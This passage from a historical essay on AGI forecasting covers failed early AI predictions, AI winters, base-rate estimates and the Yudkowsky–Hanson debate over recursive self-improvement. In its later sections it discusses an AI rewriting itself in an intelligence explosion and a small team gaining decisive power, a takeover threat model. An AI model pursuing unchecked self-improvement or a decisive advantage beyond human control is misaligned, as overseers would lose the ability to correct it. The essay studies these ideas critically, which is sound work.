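For example, suppose one program gets a perfect score in a single environment that takes 30 bits to describe, and nothing elsewhere. Its intelligence is 2⁻³⁰, or about one billionth. Another program gets only half the possible reward in a single environment that takes 10 bits to describe, so its intelligence is ½ × 2⁻¹⁰, or about one two-thousandth. The second program scores about 500,000 times as high. To score well, an agent must learn to do well in many different environments, starting with the simple ones,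 so a specialist like Deep Blue would score very badly.

The formula has an advantage over the Turing test and the employment test because it doesn't refer to people. It also measures degrees of intelligence, which Goertzel and Pennachin's verbal definition of AGI did not. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure can find the shortest program for each of them. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length, so two people who choose different languages can rank the same agents differently.

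Hutter had already described mathematically the best possible agent by a standard of this kind. It considers every program that could explain what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, because it needs unlimited computing power. Goertzel and Pennachin said that this kind of work gave AGI a meaningful goal but was not a practical way to reach it. For an optimist, though, it meant that researchers no longer had to ask what general intelligence was and could look for ways to approximate it on real machines.

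The formula does not give a date, since it does not specify how hard the approximation would be or what a typical person would score, so Legg's forecast was a separate judgement. By 2013 he was giving even odds that people would build AGI by 2028. He had by then co-founded DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought, and he repeated the forecast in autumn 2023, according to Futurism's *Matter of Time*.

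Legg's estimate of even odds by 2028 is a much weaker claim than the Singularity Institute's guess of 2008 or 2010, because it also gives a 50% chance that AGI comes later or never. It could also prove right if any project succeeded, whereas Goertzel's claim that Novamente might get there in five years needed his design to be right, his funding to arrive and his team to finish on time.

### No shared test

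Most AI researchers in the mid-2000s judged a method by results that other people could check. Stanley, for example, had to finish the same desert course as its rivals. None of the AGI designs had a comparable result. Their supporters could offer an architecture, an argument for it and perhaps a demonstration, but a sceptic had no way to tell an unfinished design that would eventually work from one that never would.

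AGI researchers said much the same. Adams and colleagues thought that, apart from the technical and theoretical problems, the greatest obstacle was the lack of a common framework for working together and comparing results. They wrote that there were nearly as many AGI architectures as researchers. They also warned that unless researchers specified the task and the environment properly, a demonstration might be convincing but very hard for others to repeat.

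Defenders of the designs could fairly reply that the existing tests favoured narrow AI. A program written only to play fetch would probably beat Novamente at fetch, but that would not test what Novamente was built for. It was easy to describe a better test, in which the same program would attempt several unrelated tasks without being reprogrammed in between. Adams and colleagues listed the ability to do this first among their requirements for an AGI. A program that passed even a simple version of the test would have been strong evidence for its design. Virtual characters that learned a few tricks from a teacher were a small step towards passing it.

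Adams and colleagues quoted a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not be extendable to the rest without losing what it already does. This question would have remained open even if Goertzel's project had partly succeeded, because he planned to build an artificial infant first and then take it through the stages of childhood. Adams and colleagues proposed seven test scenarios, arranged by the stages of human development, but their article did not appear until 2012, six years into Goertzel's ten-year timeline.

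## Did the record of failed predictions justify caution?

Many people in the mid-2000s answered forecasts like Goertzel's by pointing out that AI researchers had made such forecasts before and been wrong. American Heritage (2001) said that thinking computers had once seemed imminent but were now far off, and quoted Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon as examples. Kassan cited fifty years of failure to support his view that the goal was a mirage. The strength of this argument depends on how many researchers made such predictions and what they predicted.

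### The predictions of 1957 to 1970

For *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser tracked down the original sources of many early predictions and read them in context. The best-known predictions came from Simon and Minsky, who helped found the field, and from I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptographer.

| Who and when | What he predicted | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is the world chess champion | 1967 |
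| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence | Within our lifetime |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that can design a better machine | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | Probably by 2000 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is substantially solved | Within a generation |
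| Good, 1970 | The same machine as in 1965 | 1994, give or take ten years |

Most of these predictions had clearly failed by 2005. A computer did beat the world chess champion, but thirty years later than Simon expected. Minsky's 1961 remark could still have come true, since he lived until 2016.

Good hedged his 1959 estimate. He predicted 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. The estimate applied only if someone built the machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 he had moved his central date from 1979 to 1994, so in eleven years the expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24.

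Muehlhauser thought that people exaggerate Simon's 1960 prediction, because Simon went on to say that men would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This defence is weak, because people can have a comparative advantage in the tasks machines do relatively least well even if machines can do everything. In the same year, Simon also expected that in much less than 25 years it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations", as the historian Thomas Haigh reports in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in Communications of the ACM. Simon seems to have predicted something close to human-level AI, and he was wrong.

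The most extreme quotation of the period is much less reliable. In 1970 Life magazine printed an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said his team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

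It is less clear what Minsky did believe in 1970. He later said he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest such statement by McCarthy that Muehlhauser found dates from 1977. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable wishful and commonly said "give us 15 years". If his report is accurate, optimism was widespread even if the disputed quotation is wrong.

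### What other researchers expected

Famous failed predictions are a biased sample of what researchers thought, since people repeat them because they failed. Muehlhauser found that in the vast majority of early AI publications, researchers gave no indication of how fast they expected progress to be. He suggested that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

Some researchers voiced doubts. At a panel discussion in 1961, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the 1956 workshop, said that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, and that inventing it might be very difficult. McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade another panellist, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Minsky offered bets on what an existing computer, the IBM 704, could do with the right program.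 Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

The earliest systematic evidence is Donald Michie's 1972 survey. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. In rounded figures, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later. By 2005, only the first group's prediction had failed, because the other respondents had chosen periods that ran to 2022 or beyond.

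Michie's survey shows that by 1972 the famous predictions were not typical of the people closest to the work. It came at the end of the most optimistic period, so it isn't evidence of what a typical researcher thought in 1960.

### Expert systems and the AI winters

Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility afterwards. AI had a much larger commercial boom in the 1980s, but that boom was about expert systems such as MYCIN, which were rule-based programs for one narrow task. He examined a collection of published forecasts that contains only three predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated from trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

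There was at least one exception, Lenat's failed forecast for Cyc, which was close to a prediction of human-level AI. But many older researchers remembered the 1960s and warned against repeating them. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel at AAAI's annual meeting by saying that expectations were probably too high and could end in disaster. He and others called the disaster an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse after expectations are disappointed.

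The AI boom collapsed within a few years. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another of his columns for Communications of the ACM, Haigh explains that companies bought expert systems to automate expertise and then had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, which had the best-known system, employed 59 technical staff on this work. DARPA gave up its driverless military vehicle project at the end of 1987. These failures were a good reason to distrust claims about the business value of AI products, but they don't show that researchers had again expected general intelligence too soon.

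The claim that AI is always over-predicted therefore rests mostly on one period. The predictions also came from a small group of people who knew each other and shared some assumptions. Many AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that the principles behind great chess would also be those behind all intelligence. Several predictions that fail because of the same false assumption are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

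Historians disagree about how badly the failure of the early predictions hurt the field. In a common account, a first AI winter lasted from 1974 to 1980, following a critical report to the British government by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. Nilsson's 2009 history calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept funding up. In the 2004 edition of Pamela McCorduck's history, the computer scientist Danny Hillis recalls finding MIT's laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974. He says that a few years later the problems looked harder and the early demonstrations had turned out to be only demonstrations.

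Haigh denies that there was a first AI winter. He found that SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. These accounts are compatible if a few famous laboratories lost military money while AI spread to many other universities. Haigh points out that people from the famous laboratories were the most likely to write memoirs, so their bad years may have been mistaken for the whole field's. Membership figures measure interest in AI, though, and SIGART's new members may not have expected human-level AI soon.

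The funding cuts also had causes unrelated to progress. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. In the same year the US Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred DARPA's predecessor from funding research without a direct military use. An AI winter is therefore poor evidence of how hard it is to achieve general intelligence.

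### A collection of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, which two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that expert predictions contradicted each other and were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past predictions that had failed.

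To compare the predictions, Armstrong had to reduce each one to a single date. He explained his rules in *AI timeline prediction data*:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year.
- If the source reported several experts' opinions, he used the median expert's.
- If the forecaster dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

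These rules are reasonable for a narrow range but misleading for a wide one. The midpoint rule would turn McCarthy's 2004 answer of 5 to 500 years into a prediction of AI in 2256.

The comparison with non-experts attracted attention because it suggested that working in AI taught people nothing about when the field would succeed. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) found that this result came from a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016) agreed in a post with the same title, explaining that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about the meaning of the data he had coded. Grace could find the error only because they had published their data. The correction removes one reason to ignore experts, but it doesn't show that experts predict well.

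Muehlhauser found a different problem that also affects the clustering. About 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The collection's compilers worked with the Singularity Institute, whose founder, Yudkowsky, belonged to the futurist group. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. Muehlhauser thought that searchers with contacts among machine learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

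So the cluster at 15 to 25 years may largely reflect what one social network expected. The collection is even weaker evidence about accuracy. More than a third of the 65 forecasts were at most a year old in 2012, so hardly any of those could have been proved right or wrong by then. Only five of the 65 came from the scientists whose failures had first made people suspicious.

Individual forecasts from 2004 to 2008 don't fit the cluster well. In 2006 Kurzweil predicted AI in 25 years and Goertzel in ten, while Nilsson, at about the same time, thought it would take fifty years or longer. Armstrong himself predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207, a date he later disowned. These four forecasters were not a random sample either.

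Muehlhauser still thought there was some truth in the joke that AI is always twenty years away. In his review of timelines, he suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon without a clear path and more than 50 seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. From a chart of published forecasts, he estimated that the median predicted date had moved about one year later each year. If that is right, many of the dates reflected what felt reasonable to say more than the state of AI research.

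### How researchers responded to the record

The worst case McDermott imagined in 1984 included everybody hurriedly renaming their research projects. In *Between the Booms*, also in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how this happened. Companies that still automated decisions with hand-written rules stopped calling the programs expert systems and called them "business logic". Neural network researchers usually called their field machine learning, partly because the AI winter had stigmatized the name "artificial intelligence" and partly because supporters of the logical approach dominated the AI societies.

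Haigh places the mid-2000s near the end of an AI winter that lasted two decades. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. By 2010, the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language books less than a third as often as at its peak, and the rate was still falling.

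Researchers also became more careful about their goals. Rodney Brooks wrote in 1991 that nobody talked any more about replicating the full range of human intelligence, and that he saw instead "a retreat into specialized subproblems". This kind of retreat makes public statements hard to interpret, because an academic who privately thought general intelligence might be close had good reason not to say so. That fits Goertzel's experience that many academics were more interested in the subject than they admitted at work. People in the AGI projects were under the opposite pressure, if Yudkowsky's account of them is right, so forecasts from both communities may have been more extreme than their members believed.

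The change of name also affected who counted as an AI researcher. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested. A poll at an AI conference in 2006 could therefore have missed many machine learning researchers.

### Later dates, or an overcorrection?

There is a good argument that the early failures still mattered in 2005. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) attributes AI's repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment partly to how little researchers understand about the nature and complexity of intelligence. In the mid-2000s, McCarthy and many others thought that fundamental ideas were still missing. A forecaster who still lacked the knowledge Simon had lacked could easily underestimate the problem as he had.

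How much later this should have made people's dates is another matter. A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea. Suppose that each year of research has the same unknown chance of producing general intelligence, and that at the start every value of that chance is equally plausible. After *n* years without success, the probability of success within the next *m* years is then

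*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

In 2006, after 50 years of failure, this gives a 16% chance of success within the next 10 years, 33% within 25 and 50% within 50.

The rule is too optimistic when applied to the start of the field. In 1956 it would have given a 95% chance of success within 20 years, a more optimistic forecast than Simon's. A more sceptical starting point, which counts an extra fifty years of failure, still gives a 33% chance of success between 2006 and 2056. The rule also ignores the growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, and it assumes that the goal is possible. Even so, it suggests that fifty years of failure were a strong reason to doubt a confident ten-year forecast but a weak reason to rule out success in the next fifty years.

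In Michie's 1972 survey, 59% of respondents expected human-level intelligence within fifty years. At Dartmouth in 2006, only 19% of voters expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within fifty years. The Dartmouth question was stricter, so the figures don't measure the change in opinion exactly, but such a large drop is what one would expect if researchers had already corrected for the early optimism. Adding decades to the typical 2006 forecast because AI researchers are always too optimistic would have corrected for that optimism twice.

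The record was also bound to look one-sided, because a forecast can be shown to be too early once its date passes, but nobody can show that one was too late until general intelligence exists. Suppose researchers predict every year that general intelligence is twenty years away. Their forecasts will be too early until twenty years before it arrives, and too late after that. An observer in 2005 would have seen only overly optimistic forecasts fail, whether general intelligence was going to arrive in 2015 or 2205.

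Some later forecasts of AI progress were far too pessimistic, at least on narrower questions. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in 2021 expected the best program to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Progress was faster than they expected, and AI experts underestimated it even more. Test scores are a much narrower matter than general intelligence, and these errors do not show that researchers were too pessimistic in 2006, but they do show that predictions of AI progress are not always too optimistic.

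Examining the reasons behind the early forecasts would have been more useful than counting their failures. Hubert Dreyfus did this in a 1965 report, arguing that the methods of the time could not lead to general intelligence. His report is one of the five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). Muehlhauser expected to be unimpressed by Dreyfus's report, but after reading it he decided that Dreyfus had been largely right about those methods, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guessed that with less than 15 hours of study in the 1960s he might have shared the optimism, but that with more than 40 his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce.

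Many people who cited the record of failed predictions may not have based their own forecasts on it. When Muehlhauser discussed timelines with people, he sometimes changed their minds about what past failures implied, but this rarely changed their overall estimates. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technology itself. If that was already true in the mid-2000s, people who disagreed about how suddenly technologies advance would have drawn different lessons from the same failed predictions.

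## How likely was a sudden breakthrough?

People who talked about a sudden breakthrough usually meant one of two events. In one, a researcher finds an idea that few people expected and that brings general intelligence within reach. In the other, an existing machine redesigns itself, and its intelligence quickly rises far above the human level. Either could happen without the other. A surprising idea might produce a machine that stays near the human level for decades, and a machine that took a century of slow, visible work might still improve itself very fast once finished.

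For someone forecasting in 2005 when human-level AI would arrive, the main worry was a surprising idea. Rapid self-improvement affected the date only if an AI could begin it well below human level, as the Singularity Institute had hoped its seed AI would.

### No advance warning

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that both events were possible. His draft is dated 31 August 2006, almost four years after he gave up his own attempt to build a general intelligence quickly. He gave reasons to distrust other people's confidence that AI was far away, but did not predict when it would arrive.

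Most observers concluded from AI's broken promises that AI is hard. Yudkowsky agreed that it is, but he thought people had made the promises because they very easily believed they understood intelligence when they didn't. Building a star out of hydrogen is also hard, he wrote, but astronomers have no reputation for promising to do it. Someone who felt sure in 2006 that general intelligence was a century away could have been making the same mistake about their own understanding as someone who felt sure it was ten years away.

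He also objected to calling intelligence mysterious, because the word describes the observer's knowledge rather than the thing observed. Every gap in scientific knowledge looks permanent until someone fills it, because it has been there since people first became curious. He therefore argued that people's inability to explain intelligence in 2006 was no evidence that an explanation was far off.

Yudkowsky's main example was nuclear power. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could count on warning of AI far in advance, because past technological revolutions had usually surprised the people who lived through them.

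Ignorance alone doesn't show that a discovery is distant, as Yudkowsky argued, or that it is near. His example is also a biased sample, because people remember what Rutherford said for being wrong, just as they remember AI's famous failed predictions. Researchers in 2006 weren't completely ignorant either, since McCarthy's list of unsolved problems was at least some evidence that general intelligence was far off.

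### A base rate for 2004 to 2008

Forecasters can estimate how often such discoveries happen even if nobody knows how far away general intelligence is. Davidson (2021) developed a method for this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had built AGI yet. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

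The method generalises Laplace's rule, with each year of research counted as one trial. Davidson thought the rule's main fault was its starting point, since it implies a 50% chance that researchers would have succeeded in their very first year. He replaced this with a first-year chance of 1/*X*, where the forecaster chooses *X*. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the chance of success within the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is

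*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting *X* = 2 gives Laplace's rule again. For other values, the forecaster would at the start have given even odds of success within about *X* years.

Davidson chose *X* by considering other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, and other developments that transformed work and society. He favoured first-year chances between 1/1000 and 1/100, and thought anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify. For example, 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 in an estimate made in 2020.

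The same numbers give a chance of about 1.4% for the five years from 2004 to 2008. With a first-year chance of 1/300 and 48 years without success, from 1956 to the end of 2003, the chance is 1/348 for 2004 and 5/352 for the five years together.

| First-year chance | 2004 only | 2004–2008 | 2004–2053 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 1/100 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 25% |
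| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 2.0% | 9.3% | 51% |

These figures are the chances that AGI arrives at all, whether suddenly or not. No system in 2004 was anywhere near general intelligence, so an AGI in 2008 would have been a sudden breakthrough by almost any standard. The chances in the five-year column are therefore nearly the same as the chances of a sudden breakthrough.

The result depends mostly on the choice of *X*. In the second row, 48 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/348. For the same reason, it hardly matters whether Goertzel was right that few people had really tried. If serious work began only in 2000, the second row's figure for 2004 to 2008 rises from 1.4% to 1.6%. The fifty-year column also shows that the AGI researchers were relying on much more than a base rate. The median respondent at AGI-09 gave AI even odds of passing the Turing test by 2040,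 and so must have thought there was specific evidence that the field was getting close.

The method deliberately leaves out all knowledge of the state of AI. It doesn't count the problems researchers had solved or the ones they could name but not solve, and it gives a year with three people at Novamente the same weight as any other. Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years or growth in computing power instead of calendar years. This raised his 4% for 2036 to 8% and 15% respectively, because he expected both to grow fast. In the mid-2000s, attendance at AI conferences was still below its 1986 peak, so counting researchers would probably have made less difference. His central estimate also gave a 10% weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, which the table leaves out.

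A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method by the research group Epoch AI, objected that a "first trial" at building AGI makes no sense, let alone one whose probability affects all later trials. Research is certainly not a series of random yearly trials. Davidson had already answered this kind of objection, saying that the trials are a way to spread probability reasonably over the total effort AGI might need, and that other ways of spreading it give similar answers. His answer supports the formula, but *X* is still a guess, and the table's first and third rows differ by a factor of about seven.

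AI Impacts searched the history of several dozen technological trends for jumps equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2020 it reported ten events that each clearly amounted to more than a century of progress. One was the first nuclear weapon, measured by explosive power for its weight. But early nuclear bombs were comparable with ordinary ones in explosive power per dollar, so whether a technology jumped can depend on what one measures. People had suggested many of the trends because they expected to find a jump there, so randomly chosen trends would presumably show fewer. A forecaster in 2005 therefore needed a particular reason to expect a large jump in AI.

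### The comparison with a chain reaction

Yudkowsky argued that a breakthrough could be sudden once a program could improve itself. People can learn and practise, but human brains have changed little in 10,000 years. An AI could rewrite even the part of itself that does the rewriting. Each improvement might make it better at finding the next one, a process I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion.

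People doubted this because AI research had been so slow, and Yudkowsky answered them with the details of Fermi's experiment. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of neutrons in the next generation that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, one neutron leads to

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

neutrons in all, counting itself. For *k* = 0.9994 that is about 1,667, and then the reaction dies out. If *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit.

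By December 1942 Fermi's team had stacked 57 layers of graphite and uranium. They pulled out a control rod in small steps, and after each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the last step *k* was 1.0006, and the radiation kept doubling every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, long enough for the intensity to double 14 times and reach about 16,000 times its starting level.

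In the comparison, *k* is the average number of further improvements that one self-improvement triggers. The gains eventually stop if *k* is 0.9994 but continue if it is 1.0006. Researchers could therefore improve programs slowly and steadily, as the physicists had added layers, and still cause an enormous leap. The pace of AI research would also be a poor guide to how fast a finished AI would improve, since years of physics research had led to a reaction that took place in fractions of a second.

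Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* warns that Fermi could have caused a disaster if he had simply reasoned that 57 layers of the pile ought to behave much like 56. Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between those two layers. Yudkowsky still uses the example. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, published by If Anyone Builds It in an online supplement to a book he co-wrote, points out that Fermi was also lucky that no unknown effect raised *k* further as the reaction grew.

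The comparison shows that steady effort can have an abrupt result, but not that AI would behave this way, and Yudkowsky called it only loosely analogous. Fermi could calculate *k* because physicists had measured what neutrons do in uranium. Nobody had measured how many further improvements one improvement to a program makes possible, and that number might fall as the program used up the easy improvements.

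The speed also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky put the average lifetime of a neutron in the pile at about a tenth of a second, so 1,200 generations fitted into each two-minute doubling. If a program needed a month to find, test and install each round of improvements, its abilities would double once a century at the same *k*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues more generally that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero, and that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggested.

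Good had written that self-improvement would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion, but this depends on how the difficulty of the next step grows. Suppose *I* is a machine's intelligence on some scale, and the machine's rate of improvement depends on *I*:

- If the rate is proportional to *I*², intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time.
- If the rate is proportional to *I*, intelligence doubles at regular intervals.
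- If the rate is proportional to log *I*, a machine that goes from 10 to 1,000 on the scale improves only three times as fast as before, and growth is barely faster than a straight line.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argued that the logarithmic case is plausible, because chess programs show strongly diminishing returns and designing better machines may be like chess. It acknowledged that nobody can know for sure. By 2013 Yudkowsky himself was treating the matter as unsettled. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* listed open questions about the returns on reinvesting intelligence, and proposed that each side write down its assumed curve so that others could test it against history.

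The chapter's other evidence for a leap came from human evolution. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and its prefrontal cortex six times as large, yet in a few tens of thousands of years people went from living in caves to building skyscrapers. The pressure of natural selection had been steady, so a small change in the brain apparently had a huge effect. But much of the leap came from many people adding to what earlier generations had learned, which is closer to how Yudkowsky's main opponent thought progress works.

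Yudkowsky recommended assuming that arbitrarily large jumps were possible, partly as a safety policy. He gave three reasons: he thought such jumps probable, the assumption was conservative, and it discouraged people from building AI they didn't understand. The last two don't require a jump to be probable, and he said he wouldn't offer narrow confidence intervals. A reader could therefore accept the policy and still give a sudden jump a fairly low probability.

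### Hanson's replies

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this in a long series of blog posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" was their word for a very rapid takeoff.)

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to develop a set of tools useful for improving one another, keep the improvements secret, and stop only when it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but he wrote that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in all of history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

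He then gave a real example. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart foresaw what those tools would look like earlier than almost anyone, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If a small group could ever get far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, this one should have. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

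Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He didn't think Engelbart had missed a key insight, and doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped him much. If general intelligence also needed thousands of small insights, no single discovery could bring it within reach, and outsiders would see it coming for years.

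In Yudkowsky's terms, Engelbart's team had a *k* well below 1, which he attributed to its results doing too little to improve its ability to produce more. A better text editor saves an engineer some time but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, whereas an AI could improve the system that does the engineering. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. One failed project can't settle the disagreement, and Engelbart's tools differ from a self-modifying program in the way that mattered to Yudkowsky. But it was the closest either of them had to a historical test, and Hanson had chosen it because the conditions looked so favourable.

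Hanson's other main argument was that innovations spread. He listed more than a dozen factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A design that depends on a few crucial choices widens the gap, while leaks of information and shared standards narrow it. Trade between competitors that need one another's inputs also narrows it, because the winner's gains then benefit its suppliers too. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but the people who first farmed or built factories gained a much smaller lead. Hanson attributed this mainly to information having become easier to copy.

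Yudkowsky accepted all the factors on the list but disagreed about which would matter most. He expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart had shared with fellow scientists, especially if their developers thought the first project to succeed would win everything.

Leaks limit how far one project can get ahead, but they don't slow the field and may well speed it up. Hanson's argument about copying is therefore a reason to doubt that one team would take over the world, but not a reason to expect AGI later. A *Book review* (2008) of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published two months before the debate, had already separated these questions. The reviewer called Yudkowsky's chapter probably the most important in the book but found some of its claims about speed implausible. The reviewer added that the argument required only that whoever came first would gain an important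 advantage, and that this advantage depended only weakly on speed.

### The AAAI panel

While the two men were arguing, the field's professional society, AAAI, was looking into the same subject. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won the desert race, and David Waltz, who had once forecast human-level AI. The members discussed the issues by email and phone for several months and met in California in February 2009.

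Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group on these subjects suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panel's chairs also noted that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

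This is better evidence of what leading AI researchers believed than the vote at Dartmouth, because the panellists' names are public and they had months to think. But it is a weak argument, because Horvitz and Selman gave no reasons for the low probability. Some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion", and the chairs expected such work to improve understanding of how likely one was, so it is odd that they were already confident it was improbable. The disappointing pace of research wasn't a good reason for that confidence either, for someone who had understood Yudkowsky's distinction between the speed of research and the speed of what it produces.

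In a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, the panel's co-chair Bart Selman recalled that in 2008 and 2009 the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, many AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. That was a change of opinion rather than a breakthrough to general intelligence. But if five years of progress in their own field could surprise a panel of leading researchers, their confidence in 2009 wasn't much of a guide to the next few decades.

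### The argument in hindsight

If a single idea could make general intelligence achievable, a small group might find it first. The Singularity Institute, later called MIRI, based its hope of building a safe and world-altering AI on this possibility. Wei Dai began arguing against the plan in 2004 and returned to the argument in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025).

Dai argued that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. It relied on new and controversial philosophy. A small team could never be sure it had found every hidden safety problem. Success would have given a few people enormous power without the consent of the public, which wouldn't have trusted them with it. It also predictably inspired competitors such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Dai mentioned that Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and co-founded DeepMind ten years later after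 Yudkowsky introduced the founders to an investor.

None of these objections depends on a sudden breakthrough having been unlikely. The last one does fit Hanson's view that ideas leak between groups, although Yudkowsky passed on the ambition rather than a design.

Commenters disagreed about whether MIRI itself had ever seriously planned to build the AI. One who had spent about a decade around its researchers remembered the strategy as doing technical safety work, building a research field and improving decision-makers' judgement. Others cited Yudkowsky's 2001 writings, which describe building an AI.

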